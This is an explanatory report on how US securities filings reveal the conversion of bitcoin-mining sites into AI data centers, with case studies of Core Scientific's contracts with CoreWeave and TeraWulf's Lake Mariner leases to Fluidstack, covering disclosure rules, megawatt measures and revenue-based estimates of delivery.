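# Company filings as early evidence that bitcoin-mining sites are being converted to AI data centers

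## What a mining-site conversion is and what listed companies must disclose

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to the bitcoin ledger. The winner receives new coins and fees. The machines repeat a single calculation, and electricity is the largest cost of running them, so mining companies have spent years building large, plain sheds wherever they could buy a lot of power cheaply. Since 2024, several listed miners have signed contracts to use those sites instead for computers that train and run artificial intelligence.

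A conversion replaces bitcoin mining with AI computing at a site, either in modified mining buildings or in new buildings that use the site's land and power connection. The miner usually becomes a landlord. Under a hosting contract (also called colocation, and often written as a lease), it supplies space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. The tenant may not be the end user, the company whose AI work runs on those computers. Many tenants are neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack that rent out AI computing to others.

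These contracts interest people outside finance because listed companies have to publish them early. A US-listed miner that signs a major lease generally has four business days to report it, while the building may take a year or more. Investors, grid planners and governments that doubt another government's account of its AI industry can learn of a site before any AI computers are installed there. The quality of this evidence depends on what the law requires companies to disclose, what it lets them leave out, and which megawatts they count.

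### Why AI firms want the sites, and what has to change

AI firms want mining sites mainly for their grid connections. In much of the United States, a company that wants a new connection of 100 megawatts (MW) or more waits years while the utility studies the request and builds lines and a substation. A miner has already been through this process, so an AI firm that leases its site avoids the wait.

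Almost everything behind the substation is unsuitable for an AI data center. Bitcoin machines use chips that can only mine, so the miner has to sell, move or scrap them. The sheds' cooling is also inadequate. A mining machine draws a few kilowatts, and fans can cool it with outside air. One rack of Nvidia's recent AI systems draws more than 100 kilowatts, which is too much heat for air cooling, so the builder has to run liquid coolant to the chips.

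Miners have less need for backup power than AI tenants do. A miner that loses electricity for ten minutes loses ten minutes of income, and many miners earn money by switching off when the grid is short of power. A training run spread over thousands of chips can halt when a few of them fail, so AI tenants want batteries and generators. They also want floors that can carry much heavier racks and fibre-optic links by more than one route, whereas a mine can use an ordinary internet connection. Owners often find it simpler to build a new hall next to the old ones than to upgrade the old ones. "Conversion" can therefore be slightly misleading, because on many sites the miner reuses only the land, the substation and the permission to draw power.

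### Three ways to count a megawatt

Companies describe the same site with different numbers, and a reader who compares them carelessly will find contradictions that do not exist.

Utility capacity is the total power that a site can draw from the grid. Critical IT capacity is the part left for the computers after cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Billing capacity is the number of megawatts that the landlord has delivered and is charging the customer for. It starts at zero and rises, often in steps, as the landlord hands over each hall.

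TeraWulf, a US miner with a campus at Lake Mariner in western New York, signed two ten-year leases with Fluidstack in August 2025, for example. *TeraWulf to Lease New York Site to Fluidstack* (Oladimeji, 2025) reported more than 200 MW of critical IT load, which TeraWulf equated with about 250 MW of gross capacity, or 1.25 MW from the grid for every megawatt that reaches a computer. Converge Digest's *From Mining to AI* (2025) gives the same figures, but both articles trace back to the company, so they count as one source. TeraWulf planned to deliver about 40 MW of critical IT load in the first half of 2026 and all 200 MW by the end of that year. On that schedule, a description of the leases in the summer of 2026 could accurately have given 250 MW of gross capacity, 200 MW of contracted IT load or 40 MW of delivered IT load.

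The ratio of gross power to critical IT load varies with climate and cooling design, and companies do not all count the same things as gross. TeraWulf (2025), in its October release on a joint venture with Fluidstack, gave 168 MW of critical IT load against 240 MW gross, a ratio of about 1.43. Lake Mariner's third Fluidstack lease, for 160 MW, brought the tenant's total there to about 360 MW of critical IT load, according to TeraWulf (2025) in its release of 18 August. At the 1.25 ratio from the first two leases, that load would need 450 MW from the grid; at the joint venture's ratio, it would need 514 MW. Using the wrong ratio would therefore put the estimate off by 64 MW.

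The gross capacity in a lease announcement covers only the leased buildings. The whole site's utility capacity can be higher because mining halls or other tenants may share the connection.

Few companies regularly publish how much capacity they are billing for, but a reader can sometimes estimate it from revenue. Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, put the three Lake Mariner leases at about $6.7 billion over their initial ten years for more than 360 MW (*Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion*, 2025). That is roughly $1.9 million a year for each critical megawatt, so 40 MW would bring in about $19 million a quarter. If a quarterly report showed rent near that level, the company was probably billing for about 40 MW. The estimate is rough because reported revenue can include electricity charges passed on to the tenant, and a hall that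 opens in the last week of a quarter adds little to that quarter's revenue.

### From signature to rent

Anyone can read listed companies' filings in EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the evidence on conversions is in Forms 8-K (specified important events), 10-Q (quarterly reports) and 10-K (annual reports). The table shows which forms apply at each stage of a project. The 8-K item numbers follow the SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read an 8-K*.

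| Stage | Public document | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Form 8-K, Item 1.01 (material agreement) | Four business days |
| Financing | Form 8-K, Item 2.03 (debt) or Item 3.02 (private sale of shares) | Four business days |
| Removal of miners | Form 8-K, Item 2.05 (closure costs) or Item 2.06 (write-downs); some write-downs go in the 10-Q or 10-K instead | Four business days, or the next periodic report |
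| Construction | Forms 10-Q and 10-K: spending and commitments | After the quarter or year ends |
| Delivery | No specific item; a press release if the company chooses | No deadline |
| Billing | Forms 10-Q and 10-K: hosting revenue | After the quarter or year ends |
| Cancellation, if it happens | Form 8-K, Item 1.02 (termination) | Four business days |

Lake Mariner shows how the early stages overlap. A company that signs a lease still needs money for the building, and lenders hesitate when the tenant is a young company like Fluidstack. Google provided a backstop, a promise to pay the rent if Fluidstack does not. In its August release, TeraWulf put the total backstop at about $3.2 billion and said Google's stake in TeraWulf would be about 14% once Google had exercised its rights to shares. For an outsider, the backstop may be the most informative part of the disclosure, because it links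 a large AI company to a site that a much smaller company is renting.

The removal of mining machines is harder to trace. A company has to report it only if the costs or write-downs are material. If the new data halls are built on empty land, mining may continue next to them for months. Some mining companies voluntarily publish monthly production figures, and a drop in computing power at one site can reveal when the machines were removed.

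No item of Form 8-K covers construction milestones or the delivery of a finished data hall, and none specifically covers delays. A landlord that falls behind, as the miner Core Scientific did on halls for CoreWeave, has to file promptly only if something else happens, such as a material change to the contract or a cancellation. Local building permits and air-quality permits for diesel generators fill part of the gap because they are usually public, but nobody collects them in one place the way EDGAR collects filings.

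The lead time runs from the first public disclosure of a hosting contract to the first MW billed under it. It ends in the first quarter in which the company reports revenue from renting out the new halls. This rent does not prove that AI work is running, because a landlord can start charging when it hands over a hall, and the tenant may still have weeks of installing and testing to do.

### The 8-K and the test of materiality

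Item 1.01 covers a "material definitive agreement" outside the ordinary course of business, and each of those words lets something through.

A non-binding letter of intent is not a "definitive" agreement, so a miner can negotiate for a year without having to disclose the talks. It may announce them voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which covers any other event the company considers important, but no deadline applies.

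A fact is "material" if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important," a Supreme Court test that the staff of the SEC (2017) quote in their published answers on Form 8-K. The answer depends on the company. A 200 MW lease can transform a mining company but matter little to Google's parent Alphabet, whose yearly revenue is hundreds of billions of dollars. The same transaction may therefore appear in detail in the landlord's filings and not at all in the guarantor's. Fluidstack is a private company and does not file these reports.

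The staff treats a contract signed by a subsidiary as the parent's if it is material to the parent, which matters because miners often hold each site in a separate company. The staff also says that a contract that was immaterial at signing but became material later does not trigger an 8-K. The company instead attaches it to the periodic report for the period in which it became material.

Item 1.01 catches a company's first conversion more reliably than its later ones, because it exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business. This exception may matter more as the industry changes. *How to Read an 8-K* gives the example of a retail chain that leases one more store, which it generally need not report. A miner signing its first AI lease is doing something new, but a company with six AI tenants could argue that signing a seventh is ordinary business. However, Item 1.01 borrows its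 definition from the SEC's rules on exhibits, as Cooley's *Triggering Events for Form 8 K* notes, and under those rules a contract on which the business substantially depends counts even if it is routine.

The 8-K is due on the fourth business day after signing. According to the table in WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a contract signed on a Monday must be reported by Friday, and one signed on a Friday by the following Thursday, barring holidays. If the company signs within four business days before it files a 10-Q or 10-K, it may disclose the contract in that report under "Other Information" instead of filing an 8-K, so an EDGAR search limited to 8-Ks would miss it.

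The penalty for missing an Item 1.01 report is mild. When the SEC adopted the four-day deadline in 2004, it created a limited safe harbor under which failing to file the form for certain items, including Item 1.01, does not by itself count as securities fraud. The SEC can still enforce the filing duty, and the safe harbor does not cover false statements. According to Cooley, a company that files an Item 1.01 report late also keeps its access to Form S-3, the short form that lets companies sell new securities quickly. Miners probably disclose AI leases more to lift their share price than to comply with the rule, because a lease is good news for shareholders. They are more likely to announce too much too soon than to disclose too little.

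### Filed and furnished

A company can "file" information with the SEC or "furnish" it, and the two look almost alike on EDGAR. Furnished information is not subject to liability under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, and it is not automatically incorporated into the documents a company uses to sell securities, where a stricter standard applies. WilmerHale lists only two items of Form 8-K that allow furnishing, Item 2.02 for financial results and Item 7.01 for news released to satisfy the SEC's fair-disclosure rule.

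The figures that an outsider checking a conversion most wants (megawatts, delivery dates, contract value) often appear in a press release furnished under Item 7.01, while the filed text of an Item 1.01 report may contain only a paragraph on lease terms. A furnished megawatt figure is nearly as good evidence as a filed one, because the general ban on securities fraud covers both, and WilmerHale says that private plaintiffs have seldom relied on Section 18 anyway. A delivery date is weaker evidence, whether filed or furnished, because US law gives forecasts broad protection when a company includes proper warnings. A missed date shows that the forecast was wrong but is not, by itself, evidence that the company was dishonest.

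### When the contract itself becomes public

The 8-K must describe the contract but need not include it. According to a Mondaq note on the 2004 rules, the 8-K gives the date, the parties and the important terms, and the company files the agreement itself as an exhibit to its next 10-Q or 10-K. SEC staff encourage companies to attach it sooner. In 2022 they wrote that wanting to keep terms confidential was generally no longer a reason to hold a contract back, though they were answering a question about mergers. A company that attaches the contract to the 8-K must still describe it there.

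The contract a company files may be incomplete. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact parts of a contract without asking the SEC first, provided the information is not material and the company customarily and actually treats it as private (Skadden, 2024). The SEC used to require proof that publication would cause competitive harm as well, but it dropped that condition in November 2020 (Troutman Pepper, *SEC Eliminates “Competitive Harm” Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*, 2020). Companies may also leave out schedules, the attachments at the back, if they contain nothing material that the filing does not disclose elsewhere. In a data-center lease, the schedules tend to contain the floor plans, power specification and delivery milestones, so an outsider can read the filed lease and still not learn when each hall opens.

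### When a company must name its customer

Item 1.01 requires a company to name the parties to the agreement, which for a conversion includes the tenant, but it does not require the end user's name. A company that decides its lease falls outside Item 1.01 can announce it under Item 7.01 or 8.01. Neither requires the tenant's name, so the company can use a phrase like "an investment-grade technology company".

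Annual reports often identify a major customer only as "Customer A." Until November 2020, Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of filings, required companies to name any customer that provided 10% or more of revenue if losing it would seriously harm the business. The SEC then replaced that rule with a looser requirement to discuss dependence on certain customers when it is material. US accounting standards still require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, and how much, but not the customer's name.

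The 10% test also gives no early warning, because it counts revenue and a tenant pays little or nothing while its hall is under construction. Customer A appears in the accounts only once the site is running.

### Foreign companies and Form 6-K

These rules apply to companies that report as US domestic issuers. A foreign company with shares on a US exchange can often qualify as a "foreign private issuer" and use Form 6-K, which has no list of events and no four-day deadline. The company promptly submits to the SEC any important information it has made public under its home country's law, given to its stock exchange or sent to its shareholders. The SEC normally treats this material as furnished. The company's annual report, usually on Form 20-F, is due four months after the year ends, and it files no 10-Q.

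If a US domestic issuer has reported no lease after several quarters, that is weak evidence that it has not signed a major one. For a foreign miner that files Form 6-K, the lack of a report may only mean that home-country rules did not require an announcement, though the miner may still publish every lease because investors want the news.

### Half-yearly reporting: proposed, not adopted

US companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed making this optional (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). A company could file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of its 10-Qs. It would choose once a year by ticking a box and could not switch back mid-year. It would have 40 or 45 days after the half-year ended to file, depending on its size (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual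 Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026), as it does now for a 10-Q. The proposal would not affect foreign private issuers, which do not file 10-Qs (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

The half-yearly reporting rule had not taken effect by late November 2026. In *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (1 September 2026), Cahill reported considerable opposition but still expected the SEC to finish soon. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (23 November 2026), A&O Shearman described half-yearly reporting as a proposal and expected final rules on some major projects in early 2027.

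The proposal for half-yearly reporting would leave Form 8-K as it is, according to Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026), so a miner would still disclose a conversion contract within four business days. Later evidence would be delayed. If a miner with a calendar financial year starts billing for its first AI hall in January, the rent now appears in a 10-Q due by mid-May at the latest; on a half-yearly schedule it could wait until mid-August. If billing started in July, the first sign in a periodic report would move from November to the annual report the following March. The contract text would presumably be delayed too, because companies file it with the periodic report.

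Few converting miners may choose to report less often. They borrow heavily to build, and speakers at an October conference, summarised in The Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026), noted that debt covenants and regular fundraising can keep a company reporting quarterly even if the SEC allows otherwise. Nasdaq's listing rules also still require quarterly results. Filings would lose detail mainly at companies that have finished raising money, which are also the most likely to have data halls already billing customers.

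Two other SEC projects could matter as much. One would raise the size threshold for the fullest disclosure duties from $700 million to $2 billion, and the SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below it. Smaller miners would no longer need an outside auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. The other is a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, which contains the exhibit and redaction rules and the language on dependence on customers.

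### What a state would declare

A state declaration is a government's formal statement to other governments, or to an inspecting body, of the AI sites on its territory. No treaty in force requires one, but it might resemble nuclear safeguards, under which governments report their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency and inspectors check the reports. An AI declaration would presumably list every site above an agreed size, with its location, owner and operator, its utility and critical IT capacity, the number and type of AI chips, the end users, and whether the site is planned, under construction or running. It would need a cut-off date and a rule for updates, since a site can be built and reach full load between two yearly declarations. It would also have to define its megawatt figures. A listed miner's filings cover some of the same information, including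 ownership, capacity, timing and, less reliably, location. They rarely cover the chips, which normally belong to the tenant or to someone further up the chain.

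## Core Scientific and CoreWeave: the announced schedule and the actual one

Core Scientific, based in Austin, Texas, was one of North America's largest listed bitcoin miners when it agreed in June 2024 to convert several of its sites for the neocloud CoreWeave. It had come out of bankruptcy only a few months earlier. CoreWeave had kept thousands of AI chips in Core Scientific's buildings from 2019 to 2022. More than two years of forecasts and results are now public, enough to judge how reliable the first announcement was.

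### What the first announcement contained

Core Scientific announced its contracts with CoreWeave at 8:38 pm on 3 June 2024, according to the time stamp on its *Press Releases* page, and reported them to the SEC the next day. Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2024) describes a series of 12-year contracts to supply CoreWeave with about 200 MW by modifying several sites that Core Scientific already owned. The company expected to begin work early in the second half of 2024 and to have the halls operating in the first half of 2025. It estimated revenue at about $290 million a year, or more than $3.5 billion over the full term. CoreWeave would pay for the building work, and Core Scientific would repay about $300 million of that by taking up to half off each month's fee.

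Outsiders knew the customer, the size, the price and the expected construction period before any building work began. The announcement did not say which sites would be used. Core Scientific wrote only of "multiple existing, owned sites" and listed its eight data centers by state, with three in Texas, two in Georgia and one each in Kentucky, North Carolina and North Dakota. In the accompanying slides, Core Scientific (2024) added that the chosen sites had about 280 MW of capacity, which would leave about 200 MW for the computers, but again did not name the sites.

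A reader could have made a good guess that Denton, near Dallas, would be one of the sites. Core Scientific said it had picked its AI sites for their closeness to big cities and fibre lines, and in April it had announced a 72 MW expansion of its Denton mine. Denton turned out to be the largest of the sites, but the June filing did not prove this.

Core Scientific furnished the news under Item 7.01, which covers fair disclosure, rather than Item 1.01, which covers material agreements. Item 7.01 did not require it to name CoreWeave. It presumably did so because the name helped. CoreWeave had announced $7.5 billion of new financing two weeks earlier, and Core Scientific included that on its slides. CoreWeave did not list its shares until March 2025, so it had no such reports to file before then. For almost ten months, Core Scientific's filings were the main public record of this part of CoreWeave's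 expansion.

### From 200 MW to 590 MW

The June contracts gave CoreWeave 60 to 90 days to exercise options on more space. Core Scientific's slides put the sites under option at 35% of a planned 1,200 MW, or about 420 MW of gross capacity. With the 280 MW already under contract, the total was 700 MW, which the company equated with 500 MW for AI. Readers of the slides could therefore estimate in June how large the deal might become.

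Core Scientific reported in its *Form 8-K* (2024) of 25 June, under Item 7.01, that CoreWeave had exercised its first option, for about 70 MW. CoreWeave had exercised its remaining options by October, which brought the total to about 500 MW and the expected revenue to $8.7 billion over 12 years. On 26 February 2025 the two companies added about 70 MW more at Denton, and Core Scientific then put the totals at about 590 MW of critical IT load and more than $10 billion.

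The 590 MW includes an earlier contract, from March 2024, under which CoreWeave rented 16 MW in an Austin data center that Core Scientific itself leases. Core Scientific delivered that space within about three months, more than 30 days early, because the building was already a data center. The contract is therefore little evidence of how long a mine takes to convert. But Core Scientific reports the Austin rent in the same revenue line as rent from the converted halls, which complicates every estimate made from that line.

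The company identified the locations later. By February 2025 it was calling Denton an AI data center. According to the summary in *Core Scientific Q1 2025 slides* (2025), its May slides, eleven months after the first announcement, divided the 590 MW among five sites, with 260 MW at Denton and 175 MW at Dalton, Georgia.

### The schedule moves

Core Scientific changed its delivery schedule on the earnings call of 26 February 2025. According to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Adam Sullivan said the company now expected to deliver about 250 MW by the end of 2025 and all 590 MW by early 2027. Delivery of one 140 MW building had moved into early 2026. He blamed the changes on the project's size and complexity, design changes, permits, and shortages of electrical equipment.

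An analyst then asked whether the first 200 MW would still be ready by the second quarter of 2025, as the original press release had said. Sullivan replied that the company was targeting the year-end number and that each step would come "a little bit later" than first planned. This exchange, late in the call, is the clearest public statement that the company no longer expected to meet the date announced in June 2024.

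Someone who read only the day's filing could have missed the schedule change. In the press release attached to Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company reported its results and described "a clear strategy for accelerated growth" but gave no new delivery date. The slides, Core Scientific's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2024 Earnings Presentation* (2025), gave the new timeline but not the old one for comparison. A keyword search of the transcript could also miss the change, because the transcription software turned CoreWeave into "CorWeave", "Correvie" and, once, "Coral Reef", and the permitting process into the "Permian process".

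In its first-quarter release in May, Core Scientific (2025) said it was on track for 250 MW by the end of the year. It promised the first 8 MW at Denton by the end of May and about 40 MW more by the end of June. The table compares the main forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | About 200 MW operating in the first half of 2025 | At most a small part by 30 June 2025; more than 200 MW by early May 2026 |
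| February 2025 | About 250 MW by the end of 2025, Austin included | About 120 MW billing at the start of 2026; 243 MW delivered by early May |
| May 2025 | 8 MW at Denton by the end of May, about 40 MW more by the end of June | Revenue suggests a fraction of this in the third quarter |
| February 2025 | All 590 MW by early 2027 | 485 MW billing on 30 September 2026, about 105 MW to go |

The figure of 120 MW comes from press reports. The figure for May 2026 is Sullivan's, from the earnings call covered in TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Reveals $232M Texas Acquisition* (2026). Core Scientific has published billing capacity more regularly since then. Its second-quarter release (2026) gave 437 MW for mid-July, and its third-quarter release of 5 November (2026) gave 395 MW for the end of June and 485 MW for the end of September. The company added 42 MW in about two weeks of July and 48 MW in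 the following eleven. Because capacity is added unevenly, an estimate made at the end of a quarter can be far off two weeks later.

Core Scientific may still meet the end date in the last row, which it gave in February 2025. It missed its early dates by wide margins but then delivered much faster, with 90 MW in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Extrapolating from its poor results in 2025 would have produced too pessimistic a forecast for 2027.

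The lead time was between twelve and sixteen months, depending on what counts as the start of delivery. If Core Scientific handed over the first 8 MW at Denton when it said it would, billing began almost exactly twelve months after the announcement of 3 June 2024. Revenue figures neither confirm nor rule out that date, but they show that new halls were earning rent by the third quarter of 2025.

The first megawatt took twelve months, as the company had promised, but the first 200 MW took between 19 and 23 months, compared with at most 13 on the original schedule. The time to 200 MW is more useful for estimating how much computing power a site has.

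### Estimating delivery from revenue

During 2025 Core Scientific did not regularly report how many megawatts it was billing for, and the comparison table in its November 2026 release lists "N/A" for the third quarter of 2025. Revenue was the only regular evidence, and it was enough to detect the delay.

Core Scientific expected the first 200 MW to earn about $290 million a year, or $72.5 million a quarter. Core Scientific (2025) reported total second-quarter revenue of $78.6 million, including $62.4 million from its own mining and $5.6 million from hosting other people's mining machines. That leaves $10.6 million for colocation, about 15% of the expected quarterly amount.

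Even 15% is too high for the new halls, because the total includes Austin, which earned $8.5 million in the fourth quarter of 2024, before any converted hall had opened. Subtracting that leaves about $2 million, or 3% of the expected quarterly rent. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the company, since a hall that opened on 30 June would have met the deadline and earned nothing in the quarter, so the third quarter is a better test. Core Scientific (2025) reported third-quarter colocation revenue of $15.0 million, which is 21% of the expected amount with Austin and about 9% without it.

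The estimate can also give the average number of megawatts billed. The June 2024 price is $1.45 million a year per megawatt, or about $0.36 million a quarter. That price covers only rent, but colocation revenue also includes electricity that Core Scientific buys and charges on to CoreWeave at cost. In the fourth quarter of 2024, electricity made up $2.7 million of Austin's $8.5 million in colocation revenue, or 31%. If the same share holds elsewhere, the average is quarterly colocation revenue multiplied by 0.69 and divided by the quarterly price.

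| Quarter | Colocation revenue | Estimated average MW billed, Austin included | Core Scientific's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $8.5 million | 16 | 16.5 MW at the end of the quarter |
| Q2 2025 | $10.6 million | 20 | None |
| Q3 2025 | $15.0 million | 28 | None |
| Q1 2026 | $77.5 million | 147 | 243 MW delivered by early May |
| Q2 2026 | $136.7 million | 260 | 395 MW at the end of the quarter |
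| Q3 2026 | $215.4 million | 409 | 485 MW at the end of the quarter |

The 2026 rows are a fair check on the method because they can be compared with Core Scientific's own figures. The third-quarter estimate of 409 MW is between the company's 395 MW at the start of the quarter and 485 MW at the end. It is probably a little low, since the company had already reached 437 MW by mid-July. Without the correction for electricity, the same calculation gives 594 MW, which is more than CoreWeave's entire contract.

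The price per megawatt has also stayed the same. In July 2026, Core Scientific equated 437 MW with about $635 million of annualized revenue, again $1.45 million per megawatt. According to TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Pays $42M to Exit Block's Bitcoin Mining Deal* (2026), all colocation revenue still came from CoreWeave in the first half of 2026, so no other customer affects these figures.

An estimated 28 MW was earning rent on average in the third quarter of 2025, including 16.5 MW at Austin. That leaves about 12 MW of new space, whereas the May forecast implied 48 MW.

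Small changes in revenue are weak evidence of new capacity, because revenue also moves with electricity costs. Austin earned $10.3 million in the third quarter of 2024 and $8.5 million in the fourth, with no comparable change in its capacity. The $2 million rise in the second quarter of 2025 is about the same size, so it could come from the first 8 MW at Denton or from higher electricity costs. The third-quarter rise is larger, and Core Scientific attributed it to an expansion of its colocation business.

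Rent accounting is the other problem. Under US rules, a landlord generally reports rent evenly over the lease, whatever the tenant pays each month. CoreWeave gets credits of up to half its monthly fee on most of the space until it has recovered its advance payments, so the cash Core Scientific collects in the early years can fall well short of the revenue it reports. Estimating megawatts from cash receipts and the $1.45 million price would therefore give too low a figure.

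Capital spending helps show whether the landlord is still building when the halls are late. Low revenue alone doesn't show that, or the reason for the delay. Core Scientific spent $121.3 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $244.5 million in the third, and CoreWeave funded $196.4 million of the third-quarter amount. A tenant that pays for that much construction in three months has not given up on the site. Spending that doubles while rent barely moves suggests a delayed project, and both figures were public before the end of October 2025.

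### Denton and the two companies' disclosures

On 10 November 2025 CoreWeave, by then a listed company, lowered its forecasts for the year's revenue, operating income, capital spending and active power. It cited delays at "a third-party data center developer who is behind schedule" but did not name the developer.

Five weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the completion date of a large cluster at Denton, which OpenAI was to use, had slipped by several months, according to Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Class Action Lawsuit*. The builder, Core Scientific, had flagged weather delays in August 2025 and had been flagging delays from design changes, in Texas and elsewhere, "since at least February". The article also identified an end user for the site, which Core Scientific's June 2024 announcement had not done.

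Those dates put Core Scientific nine months ahead of CoreWeave in disclosing the delay, but the February call supports a narrower claim. Sullivan announced a delay on that call and attributed the permit problems to one unnamed site, though the expansion he described there fits Denton. He also said the companies had "mutually agreed upon new delivery timelines". CoreWeave therefore knew the new dates a month before its shares began trading and could have built its 2025 forecasts on them.

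The forecasts failed because deliveries then fell behind the revised dates too. Core Scientific had promised 250 MW by December but was billing for about 120 MW in January. It did not disclose this delay early, and in May it still described itself as on track. The phrase "since at least February" combines two separate delays, and only the first was public in February.

The pending merger made the second delay harder to see. On 7 July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific with its own shares. That autumn, when Core Scientific was furthest behind schedule, it announced in its third-quarter release that it would hold no earnings call and publish no slides because of the deal. Sullivan had announced the February delay in his opening remarks on a call, and analysts had then drawn out the details with their questions. Core Scientific's risk warnings did mention possible delays in converting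 mining sites, but only in general terms and without a date.

Core Scientific's shareholders did not give the merger enough votes, and the company ended the agreement on 30 October. If they had approved it, Core Scientific would probably have stopped publishing separate accounts, and outsiders would have had to look for information on these five sites in CoreWeave's much larger figures.

### The shareholder suit

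Raymond Masaitis, an investor, sued CoreWeave in federal court in New Jersey on 12 January 2026. Masaitis (2026), *Class Action Complaint*, names as defendants the company and three individuals, including chief executive Michael Intrator, but not Core Scientific. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares had risen nearly 350% after the March 2025 listing and tumbled late in the year.

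Robbins Geller's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit, in which Masaitis alleges that CoreWeave overstated its ability to meet customer demand and understated the risk of relying on a single data center supplier. He also alleges that Intrator conceded under questioning on CNBC on 11 November that the delays involved one provider and potentially more than one of its sites. According to the complaint, the share price fell more than 6% after the merger failed, more than 16% after the November forecast and 3.4% after the newspaper article.

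These are unproven allegations. The law firms that summarise them represent investors and were looking for clients, so they give only one side. The last step they list is the 13 March 2026 deadline for investors who wanted to lead the case. CoreWeave's response and any later ruling would be on the court's docket, number 2:26-cv-00355, which is the place to check before relying on the suit.

Core Scientific's public statements suggest that CoreWeave, as a tenant in regular contact with its builder, had early warning of some delay. But a defendant could argue, as companies in such cases often do, that investors could have read the same warning. Neither point settles the difficult question of whether CoreWeave knew in the summer of 2025 that the revised dates would also be missed.

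### The end of mining

Core Scientific's changing statements about bitcoin were a second sign of conversion. In June 2024 it presented the CoreWeave deal as an addition to its mining business, saying it would move mining machines from the chosen sites to its other mines and keep its "strong bitcoin mining franchise". By the end of that year it had moved all the mining machines out of two data centers meant for AI, months before the first converted hall could have opened. In February 2025 it still planned to keep about 400 MW for mining at two sites with cheap power, and its finance chief expected to buy new mining chips from Block, the payments company, later in the year.

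Core Scientific's plan changed in October 2025. In the standard company description at the end of its third-quarter release, it wrote that it intended to repurpose its remaining mining sites for colocation "as circumstances allow", while keeping control of the electricity and trying to get the best price for its machines. In February, the same description had covered only "a significant portion" of the sites. Readers tend to skip this paragraph because companies copy it from one release to the next, so it is worth comparing the versions.

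About nine months after that sentence appeared, in late July 2026, Core Scientific announced agreements with a tenant, the chip maker AMD, for another 530 MW or so at five sites. Some of the five may not be old mines, because the company has also been buying land. But a miner that says it will empty its buildings and keep their power is probably looking for a tenant.

The later steps fit that reading. Core Scientific paid $42 million in July 2026 to leave its mining deal with Block. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company expected to stop hosting other people's mining machines by the end of 2026 and was also winding down its own mining. The summary gives no date for ending the company's own mining, so it isn't evidence of a promise to leave bitcoin altogether by December. Bitcoin was already a small part of the accounts. Colocation brought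 in $215.4 million of the $232.9 million of revenue in the third quarter, and the bitcoin and other digital assets on the balance sheet had shrunk from $222.0 million at the end of 2025 to $2.7 million.

Mining output is a less reliable signal than these statements. Core Scientific mined 974 bitcoin in the fourth quarter of 2024, down 68% from 3,042 a year earlier. Roughly 50% of the earlier output would have been lost anyway, because in April 2024 the bitcoin network halved the number of new coins it issues for each block. The further drop, of about a third, reflects both the machines Core Scientific had switched off and growing competition from other miners, and the production figure does not separate the two. Revenue from hosting other people's machines is less affected by these factors, since it depends mainly on contracts. It fell from $29.8 million to $6.5 million over the same period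 as Core Scientific ended those contracts to make room for CoreWeave.

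## TeraWulf and Fluidstack at Lake Mariner: who signs the contract and who uses the computers

Outsiders knew from the first day that Fluidstack's halls would be at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, and the first ones opened almost on time. Fluidstack signed the leases and Google guaranteed part of the rent, but outsiders could not tell whose AI work would run there because TeraWulf did not name the company or companies that would use Fluidstack's space. With Core Scientific, they knew the customer but had to work out the sites and the real dates.

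### Two announcements in five days

TeraWulf announced its first two Fluidstack leases on 14 August 2025 and reported them to the SEC the same day under Item 1.01 of Form 8-K. The filed text lists the parties, the ten-year term, more than 200 MW of total critical IT load, and delivery "in two phases in 2026". The contract value and more precise dates appeared only in the attached press release and investor slides, which the company furnished rather than filed.

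The third lease followed on 18 August and had the same economic terms as the other two. It covered CB-5, which TeraWulf (2025) described as "a new purpose-built data center building".

| | CB-3 and CB-4 | CB-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 August 2025 | 18 August 2025 |
| Critical IT load | More than 200 MW | 160 MW |
| Contract value over ten years | About $3.7 billion | About $3.0 billion |
| TeraWulf's delivery forecast | About 40 MW in the first half of 2026, the rest by year-end | Operations from the second half of 2026 |
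| Google's backstop | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| TeraWulf shares Google may buy | 41.0 million | 32.5 million |

The first filing contained signs that a third lease might follow. TeraWulf had given Fluidstack 30 days of exclusive rights to CB-5 and had promised the property broker CBRE a further commission of about $20 million if Fluidstack leased more space by the end of March 2026. Fluidstack leased CB-5 four days later.

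The 8-K was also far more specific about location than Core Scientific's. An attached agreement places the leased land, about 43.5 acres, within a 621-acre property in the town of Somerset, Niagara County, and gives a street address in nearby Barker for legal notices. According to the investor slides, the campus had 500 MW of power available, with another 250 MW awaiting regulatory approval. The slides also say its design did not rely on diesel backup generators, so there may be no generator permits for outsiders to use as evidence.

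TeraWulf did not attach the Fluidstack lease. The lease was a schedule to the agreement with Google, and TeraWulf omitted the schedules, as SEC rules allow.

### The chain of parties

The agreement with Google, which begins by setting out who leases what from whom, is the best public guide to the site's legal structure.

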